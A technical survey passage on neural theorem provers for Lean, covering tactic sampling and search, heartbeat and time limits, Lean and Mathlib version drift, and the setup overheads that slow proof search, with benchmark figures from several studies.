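A goal that the program has expanded once may have no good tactic among its candidates, and best-first search never returns to ask for more. AlphaProof handles this with progressive sampling, which NanoProof and Wang and colleagues also use. The program generates another batch of tactics for a state whenever this condition holds:

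```
batches so far ≤ C · (visits)^α
```

This α is unrelated to the one in the length correction. With Wang and colleagues' settings of C = 0.05 and α = 0.6, a state gets its first six tactics immediately, a second batch after 148 visits and a third after 468. A state visited 8,192 times, the limit for a whole search in their main test, would receive 12 batches, or 72 tactics. ReProver generates 64 tactics for every state, whereas this method gives extra tactics only to states that the search keeps revisiting.

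### Cycles and duplicate tactics

Many of the tactics a generator proposes add nothing to the search. In the gcd tree above, `rw [Nat.gcd_comm]` leads back to the goal it started from. Without a check, the program could apply it again and again.

NanoProof discards a tactic if it produces a goal that is already on the path back to the root. In a representative run, this check rejected 18% of the tactics that Lean had accepted. This loses no proofs, because any proof found below the repeated goal would also work at its first appearance. The check compares goals as text, ignoring the names and order of the hypotheses, so it misses a series of rewrites that turns n into n + 0, then n + 0 + 0, and so on.

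Loops are harder to handle in HyperTree Proof Search because goals can belong to several routes. If a selected tactic would close a loop, the program deletes the tactic and restarts the pass. Lample and colleagues acknowledge that this can remove valid proofs, because the tactic might have been useful on another route to the same goal that doesn't form a loop.

Random sampling also produces duplicate tactics. NanoProof draws six tactics per state. If the model gives `simp` a probability of 0.9, all six will be `simp` more than half of the time, leaving the search with one option at that state. Kripner and Straka found that duplicates left 32% of the nodes in a representative run with fewer tactics than they should have had.

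Their fix limits how many of the six tactics may begin with the same token. The program draws the six first tokens together under this limit, and the model then completes each tactic as usual. Even in a state where `simp` dominates, a few tactics will therefore start differently. With 16 simulations per attempt, this raised the score on the MiniF2F validation problems by 2.0 percentage points, averaged over the last three checkpoints of a run. The small budget probably favors the method, since a search that can revisit states has other chances to find new tactics. The limit is the only one of NanoProof's search techniques that Kripner and Straka tested separately.

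Tactics with different text can produce the same proof state, even when a beam search generates them. Wang and colleagues merge such tactics into one branch and add up their probabilities, so the search is more likely to choose that branch. Lample and colleagues keep only the tactic that ran fastest in Lean.

### Whether best-first search is enough

Tree search with a critic is much more complicated than a queue and needs a second prediction from the model for every state. Xin, Xi and colleagues argue that this complexity is unnecessary. Their BFS-Prover solved 70.8% of the MiniF2F test problems with plain best-first search and no critic. They compare this with 65.9% for InternLM2.5-StepProver and 68.4% for HunyuanProver, which both use critics, and 63.5% for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which writes whole proofs and uses Monte Carlo tree search.

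The comparison shows that a simple search can compete, but the search may not explain the result, because the provers also differ in their models, training data and budgets. BFS-Prover could generate about 2.5 million tactics per problem, against 1.9 million for HunyuanProver and 4.9 million for InternLM2.5-StepProver. BFS-Prover had also trained on proofs from a collection of about 900,000 statements. None of its three rivals combines factorised search with a trained critic, the design used in HyperTree Proof Search, ABEL, AlphaProof and NanoProof. Kripner and Straka call it an open question whether the result carries over to that design, and they have not tested it.

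Lample and colleagues ran the closest early experiment, removing the critic from HyperTree Proof Search and giving every unsolved goal the value 0.5. On held-out theorems in Metamath, the score fell from 57.4% to 52.2%. On identities in Equations, a simple environment they built for algebra and inequalities, it fell from 78.1% to 65.6%. They didn't repeat this in Lean because experiments there needed too much processor time.

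The critic's training targets mattered as much as having a critic. When the critic learned to give 0 to every goal the search had not solved, the Equations score was 63.1%, lower than with no critic. Many of those goals were provable, but the search had not reached them.

In Lean, the best evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who ran their finished prover on the 244 MiniF2F test problems with the critic's output fixed at zero and everything else unchanged. It solved 193 problems, compared with 195 with the critic. On the problems that both versions solved, proofs averaged 17.4 tactics without the critic and 16.5 with it. The two-problem gap is too small to count as a real difference.

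The version without a critic still used an AND–OR tree, visit counts and progressive sampling, and its generator had learned from proofs that a critic-guided search had found, so this test isn't a comparison with best-first search either.

The searches also became much shorter after reinforcement learning. On the 151 problems that Wang and colleagues' prover could solve both before and after it, the median tree for a successful proof shrank from 901 nodes to three. A critic can't contribute much when a typical tree has three nodes, and the large gains that Lample and colleagues measured came from weaker generators that needed longer searches. A critic may matter less as the generator improves, or MiniF2F may just have become too easy to show its value. Separating these explanations would require running one generator with both kinds of search on theorems that still take hundreds of nodes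 to prove.

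## Time limits on tactics and on searches

A search can't continue until Lean returns a result for the current tactic, and some tactics never finish. For example, `simp` keeps rewriting a goal as long as one of its equations applies. If one equation turns a into b and another turns b into a, `simp` can run forever. A person would notice and change the line, but a prover runs thousands of tactics unattended, so it needs a limit on how long each one can run.

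Provers usually have more than one limit. DoBeVi, a search tool built on LeanDojo and described in *LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving Hinges on Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), stops any tactic after 20 seconds and any search after 1,800 seconds. Lean itself limits the work it does on one declaration, such as a theorem with its proof. Some interfaces also cap the memory of the Lean process.

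### Heartbeats

Lean measures work on a declaration in heartbeats instead of seconds. The Lean Language Reference defines a heartbeat as one "small" memory allocation by the current thread. Lean creates new expressions constantly as it elaborates a proof, so the number of allocations roughly follows the amount of work.

The option `maxHeartbeats` sets the limit, in thousands. The default is 200,000, or 200 million small allocations. A declaration that exceeds it fails with an error like this:

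```
(deterministic) timeout at `whnf`, maximum number of heartbeats (200000) has been reached
```

Here `whnf` is the routine that was running when the count reached the limit. To raise the limit for one theorem, an author writes `set_option maxHeartbeats 400000 in` above it. Setting the option to 0 removes the limit.

Lean's timeout is called "deterministic" because it limits memory allocations, and the same proof needs about the same number of allocations on a slow laptop as on a fast server. A wall-clock limit measures elapsed time, which depends on the machine and its load. A tactic that takes four seconds on an idle machine might take six on one running thirty other Lean processes, which would exceed a five-second limit. The same prover can therefore get different scores on two runs.

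Heartbeat counts change when the library changes. According to the Mathlib documentation hosted by Formalized Formal Logic, authors should not set the limit as low as possible, because unrelated changes by other contributors can push a declaration over it. Mathlib has a command that counts the heartbeats a proof uses and suggests a limit, always 200,000 times a power of two.

### Where heartbeats fall short

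A heartbeat limit doesn't cap memory use. In *Heartbeats*, a Lean community thread started by Dorais (2021), a user later asked whether 10 KB of memory per heartbeat was a reasonable estimate. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, replied that it depends on the program. A loop that allocates and frees memory uses many heartbeats but little memory, while a few very large arrays use few heartbeats but a lot of memory.

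Heartbeat limits are also a poor substitute for time limits in seconds. *Lean-auto* (2025), which compares automated proof tools on Lean theorems, uses a limit of 65,536 heartbeats to approximate a ten-second limit for its Lean code, and notes that the time limit isn't strict.

A more serious problem is that Lean checks the count only at certain points in its code. In *Evaluating tactics on mathlib*, Qian (2025) reported running tactics on Mathlib's theorems under what should have been a reasonable limit, but `aesop` ran forever on several theorems in one file and blocked the whole evaluation. Eric Wieser explained that the limit doesn't stop a tactic in a tight loop that never calls the checking function, and that requests to cancel probably don't either.

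Even when a timeout works, the program running the tactic may not be able to recover from it. A search needs to treat a slow tactic as a failed candidate and try the next one, but Lean deliberately stops ordinary error handling from catching heartbeat timeouts. Pranav cs22b015 (2026), in *Set a custom timeout for each tactic*, switched to the special function for catching them, but a kernel timeout still sometimes ended the program. The behaviour has also varied between releases. Qian (2024), in *maxHeartbeats issue when migrating from v4.13.0 to v4.14.0*, had a test program that caught these timeouts on the older version but crashed on the newer one.

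Lean 3's `try_for_time` tactic ran another tactic under a time limit. In Yang's thread *How to set tactic timeout in Lean 4?* (2023), Mario Carneiro, a Mathlib maintainer, said that Lean 4 had no equivalent and called this "a big problem". Interfaces for Lean 4 therefore tend to time tactics from outside the Lean process.

### What the tools do when time runs out

LeanDojo turns off Lean's heartbeat limit and uses a timer in its Python code instead. Its source sets a default of 600 seconds for a single tactic, which is as long as ReProver gets for an entire theorem. Unless the user lowers this default, one slow tactic can use up the time for a whole search.

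When the timer runs out, LeanDojo raises an exception, but Lean keeps running the tactic. The session is then unsafe to reuse because LeanDojo does not match replies to requests. If the caller sent another tactic and Lean then finished the old one, LeanDojo would mistake the old result for the new one. LeanDojo kills the Lean process only when the caller closes the session.

DoBeVi adds a recovery step to this design. It saves the proof context before each tactic, and after a timeout it restarts Lean and restores the context. Without this step, one faulty tactic could end a search that would otherwise have found a proof.

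Pantograph also has a timeout, but it doesn't always stop a tactic. In *Concurrency and batch processing in pantograph* (gambpang, 2025), Pantograph's lead developer, Leni Aniva, said that `aesop` had once used up all the memory and crashed the machine. Aniva's solution was to run many separate processes, save checkpoints often, and avoid `aesop` and `simp` for the time being.

Users of the Lean REPL have had the same problem. Hsia (2025), in *How to set timeout for one command for lean repl*, wanted a limit closer to execution time than `maxHeartbeats`. A caller can run its own timer and kill the REPL, but then loses every proof state it hasn't saved to a file.

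Memory needs its own limit. LeanDojo starts Lean with a `--memory` option, set to 32 GB by default in *lean_dojo.constants*, and reports a crash when the operating system kills the process for using too much memory. The option doesn't always work. Dardjonova (2025), in *limiting memory used by Lean*, got an error instead of a limit with Lean v4.21.0.

Servers that check whole proofs can enforce limits more easily, because killing a process loses only the proof it was checking. Lean Runner allows 300 seconds per proof by default and terminates any process that uses more than 8,192 MB of memory. AXLE, a proof-checking service from Axiom Math, allows up to 15 minutes. According to Axiom Math's *Changelog* (2026), the first request to each Lean version used to include about ten seconds of warm-up, which could use up part of the time limit, but an April update removed this delay.

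Since July, AXLE has also reported timeouts and memory overruns as separate errors that callers should record as final results and not retry. Not retrying makes sense for a proof that needs far more time or memory than the limits allow, but less sense for one that narrowly misses a wall-clock limit, because it might pass on a less busy server.

### How slow tactics use up a search

ReProver generates 64 tactics per state and has ten minutes per theorem. LeanDojo's *User Guide* gives a default limit of five seconds per tactic in Lean 3. If the prover runs the 64 tactics one after another and each reaches that limit, a single state takes 64 × 5 = 320 of the 600 seconds, so the search couldn't finish two such states.

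The table compares this worst case with DoBeVi's settings for MiniF2F and for ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate textbook exercises. DoBeVi varies the number of tactics per state, so the table uses the maximum.

| Prover and benchmark | Tactics per state | Limit per tactic | Worst case for one state | Limit per theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReProver | 64 | 5 s | 320 s | 600 s |
| DoBeVi, MiniF2F | 16 | 20 s | 320 s | 1,800 s |
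| DoBeVi, ProofNet | 48 | 20 s | 960 s | 1,800 s |

The worst case is rare, since most bad tactics contain a plain mistake that Lean rejects at once. But a few slow tactics per state are enough to limit the search. If 6 of ReProver's 64 tactics time out at each state, at five seconds each, they take 30 seconds, so the search can expand at most 20 states in ten minutes even if everything else takes no time. With a one-second limit, the maximum would be 100 states.

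DoBeVi's developers noticed that when several of a state's tactics fail in a row, the rest usually fail too, perhaps because the state is unlike anything in the training data. DoBeVi therefore abandons a state once the number of failures passes a threshold, usually half of its tactics. This saved a lot of time without lowering the number of theorems proved.

A time limit on the whole search also effectively limits its cost, and vice versa. *Eureka* (2026), which describes a proving service with no fixed budget per problem, reports a rank correlation of 0.97 between running time and cost.

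A proof search can fail because it reaches its time limit or because it has no states left to expand. *LeanReasoner* (2024), which uses LeanDojo's search on logical reasoning problems with a three-minute limit, distinguishes the two. A search that timed out might have succeeded with more time or a faster machine, while one that ran out of states needs a better generator or more tactics per state.

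Scores under a time limit partly measure hardware. Yang and colleagues tested ReProver on eight V100 GPUs, and the same model could expand more states in its ten minutes on newer ones. Wang and colleagues instead limit the number of search steps, which removes this effect but gives little indication of how long a search will take.

### Cutting off correct tactics

DoBeVi stops a tactic after 20 seconds to protect the rest of the budget, although its developers know that `aesop` sometimes needs longer. If a tactic would have closed a goal in 25 seconds, the search loses that branch, just as it would if the tactic ran forever, and the generator can't learn from it in expert iteration.

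The best time limit for a tactic depends on the tactic and the proof assistant. *Learning to Reason with HOL4 tactics* (2018) reports tests of several limits for a prover in HOL4, an older proof assistant. Longer limits left less time for other tactics, and very short ones stopped tactics that would have worked. The best compromise was 0.02 seconds, or 0.1 seconds for an automated prover given 16 premises. Neither figure transfers to Lean, where many useful tactics take longer.

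A limit that is too short can also harm reinforcement learning. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* compares limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds for checking a whole proof during training. Five seconds gave the worst results because even fairly simple proofs took longer than that to check. The main experiments used 15 seconds.

Another option is to train the generator to write faster tactics. In *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, Lample and colleagues compared training on the proofs that took Lean the least processor time with training on the shallowest proofs. They worried that the model would overuse slow, powerful tactics such as `ring`, `linarith` and `simp`. Favouring fast proofs cut the share of tactics that timed out by 40%. After three days of training, the prover had solved 50.4% of the MiniF2F validation problems, compared with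 47.5% when favouring the shallowest proofs.

The difference is about seven problems, so it is only modest evidence for higher scores. The drop in timeouts is more convincing, and it supports Wang and colleagues' suggestion to penalize running time to counter the long, slow tactics their own training produced.

### Proofs that time out when assembled

A proof can fail even if each of its tactics stayed within the limit. During a search, each tactic may have its own time allowance, and LeanDojo sets no heartbeat limit. But the finished proof is a single declaration, and its tactics share one allowance. If each of 30 tactics uses 10,000 heartbeats, which is 5% of Lean's default limit, together they use 300,000 and the declaration fails.

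Wall-clock time adds up in the same way. Sixteen tactics of 19 seconds each would each stay within DoBeVi's limit, but together they take 304 seconds, just over Lean Runner's default for a whole proof. The final check also includes the kernel's work on the complete proof term, which the search may not have timed.

The simplest fix is to raise `maxHeartbeats` for the theorem, if whoever checks the proof allows it. The new setting may not take effect everywhere. Robert (2025), in *maxHeartbeats ignored in some cases?*, set a limit of one billion and got an error message in which the limit was still 200,000.

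The other fix is to split the proof. De Moura confirmed in the 2021 thread that Lean resets the counter before each command, so moving part of a long proof into a separate lemma gives that part a fresh allowance. This suits provers that plan a proof as a series of `have` statements and search for each one separately, since those pieces otherwise end up in one declaration. AXLE's `have2lemma` tool turns `have` statements into lemmas. Another AXLE tool reports the heartbeats and running time of each declaration, so a prover can find those that use the most resources before it submits the proof.

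## Lean and Mathlib versions

Lean and Mathlib keep changing, so a proof that compiles today may fail in a few months even if nobody edits it. These changes can break a neural prover in four places. The extraction tool reads Lean's internal data, the interface has to match one Lean version, the generator has learned the names in one version of Mathlib, and the benchmark's statements have to compile.

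### One toolchain, one Mathlib commit

Every Lean project has a `lean-toolchain` file, a single line that names an exact Lean version, such as `leanprover/lean4:v4.27.0`. Another file records the exact Mathlib commit that the project uses. Mathlib has its own toolchain file, and the two toolchain files have to agree. *Lean Refactor* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a paper about shortening Lean proofs, quotes a comment on this from a community thread: "It needs to be the exact same version." In a 2025 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, Eric Wieser told a user who wanted a different Lean version to change the Mathlib version instead of the toolchain.

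The strictness comes partly from compiled files. Compiling Mathlib is slow, so most people download it precompiled, but Lean does not load files compiled with a different toolchain. A project that is one release off therefore has to compile Mathlib from source, which may fail.

According to the Lean community's *The Lean Github ecosystem*, a stable version of Lean comes out at the end of each month, followed immediately by the first release candidate (trial version) of the next. Lean's *Release Notes* list 13 stable versions between February 2024 and March 2025, from v4.5.0 to v4.17.0. By November 2026, projects were using v4.36.0 and the first release candidate for v4.37.0.

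Mathlib is updated alongside Lean releases. Lean's checklist for release managers, *Releasing a stable version*, requires Mathlib to have a reviewed branch that works with the new Lean version before the first release candidate comes out. After the stable release, the managers tag the matching Mathlib commit and update the Lean REPL. The tagged commits are the obvious ones for a prover to pin.

### How quickly proofs break

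Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025) explain in *Growing Mathlib* that old code stops compiling because Mathlib's contributors constantly generalise theorems, reorganise files and change syntax. Most of the repairs other projects need as a result are simple, such as replacing an old theorem or file name.

A proof can also break even if every name in it still exists. Baanen and colleagues distinguish "flexible" tactics such as `simp`, which work on many kinds of goal, from "rigid" ones such as `rw`, which make one specific change. If a new library equation lets `simp` simplify a goal further, the `rw` on the next line may find nothing to rewrite. Mathlib has an automatic check that warns against putting a rigid tactic after a flexible one. Training that does not reward durable proofs gives a generator no incentive to avoid this pattern.

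Lu and colleagues measured the decay by taking proofs that compile with Lean v4.19.0 and recompiling them, unchanged, with each later release up to v4.29.0. The proofs were for problems from MiniF2F and PutnamBench, a harder benchmark based on a university competition. The researchers tested the original long proofs and the shorter versions that their system had made from them. The table shows how many still compiled.

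| Lean version | MiniF2F, long | MiniF2F, shortened | PutnamBench, long | PutnamBench, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4.19.0 | 194 | 194 | 75 | 75 |
| v4.20.1 | 194 | 194 | 71 | 71 |
| v4.22.0 | 187 | 189 | 64 | 64 |
| v4.23.0 | 151 | 175 | 61 | 51 |
| v4.26.0 | 141 | 168 | 58 | 48 |
| v4.29.0 | 140 | 166 | 52 | 43 |

Over ten releases, 28% of the long proofs on MiniF2F and 31% of those on PutnamBench broke. Of the 54 lost MiniF2F proofs, 36 broke between v4.22.0 and v4.23.0. Shortened proofs broke less often on MiniF2F but more often on PutnamBench, and Lu and colleagues conclude only that the effect of shortening depends on the collection. A shorter proof has fewer lines that can fail, but it may rely more on powerful tactics whose behaviour changes between releases.

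Missing names probably explain little of that sudden drop. *Pruned or Rewritten?* (2026), a study of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, compares two Mathlib commits 153 commits apart. One version of the proof uses 69,633 names defined outside it, and only 16 of them are missing from the other commit's environment. MiniF2F proofs use fewer than three library results on average, so at a similar rate few of them would lose one in a month. A change to a common tactic or the removal of one very popular lemma would better explain the drop, but Lu and colleagues don't report the causes.

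Whole projects break far more often than single proofs, because one broken line is enough for a project to count as broken. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) describes an archive of formalised mathematics that AI agents maintain, with projects averaging about 15,000 lines, and reports how many projects failed to compile at each upgrade. The move from the first release candidate for 4.32.0 to the first for 4.33.0 broke 100 of 143 projects. Moving to the second candidate for 4.33.0 broke 19 of 145, and the next upgrade broke only 3 of 148. The move from the first candidate for 4.34.0 to the stable 4.34.0 then broke 97 of 191, so the version number is evidently a poor guide to how much will break.

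### Lean 3 to Lean 4

The move from Lean 3 to Lean 4 was the most disruptive version change, because the two are incompatible languages with separate Mathlibs. Naming conventions also changed, so `nat.mod_self` in the gcd proof became `Nat.mod_self`. A generator trained on Lean 3 would therefore get most library names wrong in Lean 4, even for theorems that had not otherwise changed.

The community finished porting Mathlib to Lean 4 in 2023, and Lean 4 had its first stable release that September. When Yang and colleagues added support for Lean 4, they knew of no earlier work on learned provers in that version. *Enhancing Neural Theorem Proving through Data Augmentation and Dynamic Sampling Method* (2023) still used Lean 3 for its experiments, on the grounds that the port was in progress and that standard test sets such as MiniF2F were available only in Lean 3.

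A tool largely automates migration from Lean 3 to Lean 4, but it doesn't handle every statement. *Discover and Prove* (2026), published two and a half years after Lean 4's first stable release, still required porting FIMO, a set of olympiad problems that was public only in Lean 3. Some tactics had new names, parts of Mathlib had been reorganised, and some constructions needed rewriting by hand. Annotators ported every problem and checked that each statement compiled and still matched the original.

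Updating old Lean 4 code to a newer version takes similar work on a smaller scale. For *LeanReviewBench* (2026), researchers rebuilt old snapshots of several projects with Lean 4.34.1. They updated imports, adapted code to changed interfaces and spelled out arguments that Lean no longer inferred. They abandoned any candidate that would have needed new mathematical work.

### Extraction tools and interfaces

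The extraction tool in Yang and colleagues' LeanDojo has a minimum supported version for both Lean 3 and Lean 4. According to LeanDojo's documentation, the Lean 3 patch can't be applied to versions before v3.42.1. The Lean 4 program, `ExtractData.lean`, needs v4.3.0-rc2 or later and can break whenever Lean's internal data changes. Projects on earlier Lean 4 versions need a legacy branch of the code.

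A tool that specifies a minimum Lean version may not work with the newest one, which was one reason the *Seed-Prover* team built LooKeng. LooKeng's command-line tool lets users manage and switch between several Lean versions.

The original LeanDojo library is deprecated, and its developers direct new projects to LeanDojo-v2. Hsiang, Adkisson and colleagues present it in *LeanDojo-v2* as a single package for extracting data, fine-tuning models and searching for proofs. It keeps the original tracing code but runs tactics through Pantograph instead of LeanDojo's interface.

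The successor still depends on specific Lean versions. Tracing a project fails unless the Lean version it uses is installed on the machine. The successor's documentation also advises users to reinstall Pantograph from source whenever Lean changes, which suits someone who follows the latest Lean. Each Pantograph release supports one Lean version, so a user with an older project has to find the release that matches its toolchain.

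Extracted data is also tied to specific versions of Lean and Mathlib. Opening a theorem from Yang and colleagues' Lean 4 dataset in its original file requires the October 2023 commit of Mathlib and the matching Lean version.

### Names the generator remembers

A generator's information about Mathlib is stored in its weights, so reinstalling the interface doesn't update it. Lu and colleagues found that the training cut-offs of the recent general-purpose models they examined all fell before Mathlib's newest releases. A model may therefore propose a lemma under a name that Mathlib has dropped, and its training data can't include lemmas added after its cut-off.

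*Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often models use names that don't exist. It covers four OpenAI models that translated textbook exercises and competition problems into Lean statements. Unknown names account for 34% to 50% of each model's failures on ProofNet#, a corrected version of the ProofNet exercises, and 10% to 21% on MiniF2F, whose problems need fewer specialised definitions.

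*Construction-Verification* (2026), a benchmark for applied mathematics, classifies 3,189 error messages from DeepSeek-R1's code. Of these, 47.3% came from calls to theorems or definitions that don't exist, and 4.8% came from basic formatting mistakes.

These percentages are upper limits on the effect of version changes, because neither study separates outdated names from invented ones. One example, `SimpleGroup` in place of Mathlib's `IsSimpleGroup`, looks like a guess rather than an old name. The models are also general-purpose and write whole statements or proofs. A tactic generator trained on recent Mathlib steps should do better, at least at first.

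In a search, a missing name does little harm by itself because Lean rejects the tactic at once. But if several candidates for a state use the same outdated lemma, they all fail, and the search may abandon the state even though the proposed approach was right.

### Scores from different versions

Benchmarks also become outdated as Lean changes, even if they contain only statements. When Kripner and Straka prepared practice problems for NanoProof from the NuminaMath-LEAN collection, 5,529 statements, about 5% of the total, were incompatible with Lean v4.27. A collection of complete proofs would presumably lose more, since a proof has more parts that can break.

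Updating a statement can change how hard it is to prove. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives an example from ProofNet, an exercise about perfect sets, which are closed sets with no isolated points. Mathlib had no definition of perfect sets when ProofNet came out, so the exercise spelled out the condition using cluster points. The newer ProofNet# uses Mathlib's `Perfect`. The two versions are mathematically equivalent, but a prover can apply the library's theorems about `Perfect` directly to the new one, while the old one first needs a proof that the definitions agree.

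Repeated porting has also produced several versions of MiniF2F. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list five widely used ones and say that researchers often don't specify which one they tested on. Their automatic checks found 13 certified defects, such as statements with a counterexample, in an early Lean 4 port, six in a later revision of that port, and none in Harmonic's version. Because false statements can't be proved, the choice of version alone can change a score by a point or more.

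Even a careful comparison of provers may need more than one Lean version. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) tested three provers in Lean v4.9.0, to match their original papers, and a fourth in v4.17.0. Running all four in one version would have penalised any prover whose training data came from another. But because the tactics and library differ between the two versions, some of the difference in scores may come from Lean. Kripner and Straka describe their own comparison with other provers as "heterogeneous in Lean versions".

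Small gaps between published scores mean little unless the Lean and Mathlib versions match. This caution does not apply to a thirty-point gap or to a comparison within one paper that uses a single toolchain.

### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to pin the training data, the interface and the benchmark to one toolchain, so that nothing breaks. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that anyone who releases a benchmark state the Lean and Mathlib versions it was made for. The drawback of pinning is that the prover gets no new lemmas, no bug fixes and no improved tactics, such as the stronger integer-arithmetic tactic `lia` in Lean 4.33. Its proofs may also fail in the project of a user who has upgraded.

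Some groups run a separate server for each version. *Seed-Prover* used Lean v4.14.0 for most of its tests and v4.16.0 for MiniCTX-v2, a set of problems from recent research projects. LooKeng supports several versions, which makes switching easy. Each version still needs its own Lean installation, compiled Mathlib and running processes, and the generator's knowledge of lemma names does not change with the version.

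Retracing Mathlib and training again is the thorough solution. Tracing takes only about an hour, so most of the time goes to training. LeanDojo-v2 keeps a database of traced projects and can add new unproved theorems without retracing everything. By default it doesn't trace a project's dependencies, but its retrieval-based agent needs them for training, and for most projects they include Mathlib. A new trace also creates a new test set, so developers have to rerun older provers before they can compare results.

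Retrieval over the current library avoids retraining the generator. A retriever like ReProver's can compute vectors for the lemmas of a new Mathlib version and prepend the current names of the retrieved lemmas to the proof state. Agents can also search the library themselves. *AIProver* (2026), an agent that formalises research mathematics, has instructions that give a pinned toolchain and the location of the matching Mathlib source. It is told to search there, or with a lemma search tool, whenever it isn't certain that a name exists. Each search takes time and lengthens the model's input.

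Matching retrieval to the Lean version seems to help, but only a little. Lu and colleagues gave two models advice on shortening PutnamBench proofs, taken from a database that records which Lean versions each piece of advice works with. One of the models, GPT-OSS-20B, had a training cut-off before all three Lean versions tested. In v4.22.0, it shortened proofs by 27.6% without advice, 27.8% with unfiltered advice and 30.3% with advice filtered for that version. Filtering gave the best result in four of the six combinations of model and version. It didn't help consistently in v4.14.0, the oldest version, which Lu and colleagues attribute to how little of the advice worked there. They also have to recheck the database against each new Lean version.

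For renamed theorems there is a more direct fix. When Mathlib's contributors rename something, they leave the old name in place with a marker like this:

```
@[deprecated new_name (since := "2026-03-01")]
alias old_name := new_name
```

A proof that uses `old_name` still compiles, and Lean prints a warning that gives the replacement. An interface could use these warnings to correct a generator's tactics automatically, and a developer could collect the deprecation markers from many releases into one table of old and new names. Baanen and colleagues say that the markers stay for several months. A model whose training cut-off is a year or more old will use names whose markers have already been removed, so only a saved table would help it. The table cannot repair a proof that broke because a theorem's hypotheses changed or `simp` behaves differently.

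Existing proofs need maintenance as Lean and Mathlib change. Since version 4.22, Lean's template for new mathematics projects has included a workflow that upgrades both automatically. For Lean Pool, a program builds the whole archive with each new release and sends the failing projects to AI agents for repair. In the upgrade to stable 4.34.0, the agents' first repairs weren't enough, and the archive passed the full build after further changes to shared code.

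## Overheads that slow a prover

Even with matching versions and a good generator, a prover can spend nearly all its time on setup. Before Lean can run a tactic, it needs Mathlib in memory and the proof state that the tactic applies to. A program that rebuilds both for every tactic may wait more than a minute for a result that takes Lean 50 milliseconds to compute.

### The cost of one tactic

The time for one attempted tactic has five parts:

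```
time = load Mathlib
     + elaborate the theorem up to the current goal
     + generate the tactic
     + run the tactic
     + print the new state
```

`import Mathlib` has to open a compiled `.olean` file for each library file, more than 9,000 in total (Ullrich, 2026, *A deep dive into Lean's processing pipeline*). Lean then elaborates the theorem's statement and every proof step before the goal. This is quick when the goal is at the start of a proof, but a gap halfway through a long draft may come after several slow tactics.

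Generation time depends on the model's size and the length of its output. A model that reasons in words before writing a tactic takes much longer than NanoProof's small model, which writes only short tactics.

Running the tactic is usually fast. In *Keep the Proof State Live*, Shen and Shi (2026) found that 95% of 833 tactic runs took no more than 289 milliseconds, though `aesop` sometimes needed several seconds. Their timings don't cover printing a new state, because their program returns only whether the tactic closed the goal. Printing takes longer for goals with many hypotheses or large terms. The text can get very long, and Axiom Math caps the output of AXLE's tool for printing proof states at 10 million characters.

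A prover that keeps Lean running can spread the first two parts over many tactics:

| Part | Hardware | How often a prover that keeps its states pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| Load Mathlib | Disk, memory and CPU | Once per Lean process |
| Elaborate up to the goal | CPU | Once per theorem |
| Generate | GPU | For every tactic |
| Run | CPU | For every tactic |
| Print | CPU | For every tactic that leaves goals open |

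If a process takes five seconds to load Mathlib and then runs 1,000 tactics, loading adds only five milliseconds to each.

### The snapshotting study

Shen and Shi (May 2026) studied a setting in which each tactic incurs the full overhead. A language model drafts a proof with `sorry` in the gaps, and a program tries the same seven tactics on every gap: `aesop`, `norm_num`, `omega`, `ring`, `linarith`, `decide` and `simp`. In the standard version, each pairing of a tactic with a gap, called a branch, gets its own copy of the project and compiles it with `lake build`, Lean's build command.

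Shen and Shi estimate that loading Mathlib takes about 60 seconds per branch, and that elaborating the theorem up to the gap takes another 18 to 735 seconds, depending on the theorem. The tactic itself typically takes between a few milliseconds and 500 milliseconds, so setup takes more than 99% of a branch's time.

A draft with four gaps has 7 × 4 = 28 branches. On a simple theorem each branch takes about 75 seconds, 60 for the import and 15 for the theorem. Their laptop has enough memory for two builds at a time, which makes 14 rounds:

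```
28 branches / 2 workers = 14 rounds
14 rounds × 75 s        = 1,050 s = 17.5 minutes
```

At an average of 45 milliseconds per tactic, the 28 tactics account for little more than one second of computation.

Shen and Shi's remedy reuses the elaborated states that Lean's editor server already stores. While someone edits a file, the server keeps the state at each point so that it doesn't have to redo the lines above an edit. Other programs normally can't start a search from these states, so Shen and Shi added three requests to the server. One checks that the feature is available, another captures the state at a `sorry`, and the last runs a list of tactics on a captured state in parallel.

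Copying, or forking, a state takes little memory because nearly all of it never changes. The environment, with all of Mathlib's definitions and theorems, takes up 2 to 4 GB, but every branch can read the same copy. Each branch needs its own copy of only the metavariable context, the record of the proof's holes and what fills them, which is typically a few kilobytes. Building each branch from scratch takes about 3 GB, so memory limits how many can run at once. On one simple theorem, seven tactics took 0.58 seconds in parallel, compared with 1.43 seconds one after another.

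The tests used 48 MiniF2F problems. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the drafts for three, and the researchers wrote the other 45 by hand, with gaps that at least one of the seven tactics could close. The table covers those 45.

| Gaps | Problems | Branches | Average time with snapshots | Average time with fresh builds | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 196 s | 1,537 s | 7.9× |
| 2 | 19 | 14 | 136 s | 1,291 s | 9.4× |
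| 3 | 11 | 21 | 131 s | 1,811 s | 13.8× |
| 4 | 7 | 28 | 125 s | 3,478 s | 24.6× |
| 5 | 3 | 35 | 141 s | 4,436 s | 29.8× |

The speed-ups on individual problems ranged from 5.6 to 50 times, with a median of 9.7 and a mean of 14. They grow with the number of gaps because the snapshot version does the set-up only once, however many branches follow.

Snapshots don't change which theorems the program can prove, since both versions run the same tactics on the same drafts. They require a modified copy of Lean, which Shen and Shi built from v4.25.1. Their program also restarts the server for each theorem, so it still loads Mathlib each time.

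### A weak baseline

The median of 9.7 is relative to a program that starts from scratch for every tactic, which most step-by-step provers don't do. Stateful interfaces such as LeanDojo, Pantograph and the Lean REPL load Mathlib and elaborate the theorem at most once per search. Even restoring a state from disk takes fairly little work. According to the REPL's page on Reservoir, the saved file contains only the changes relative to the imports, and the REPL maps it into memory instead of reading it all in.

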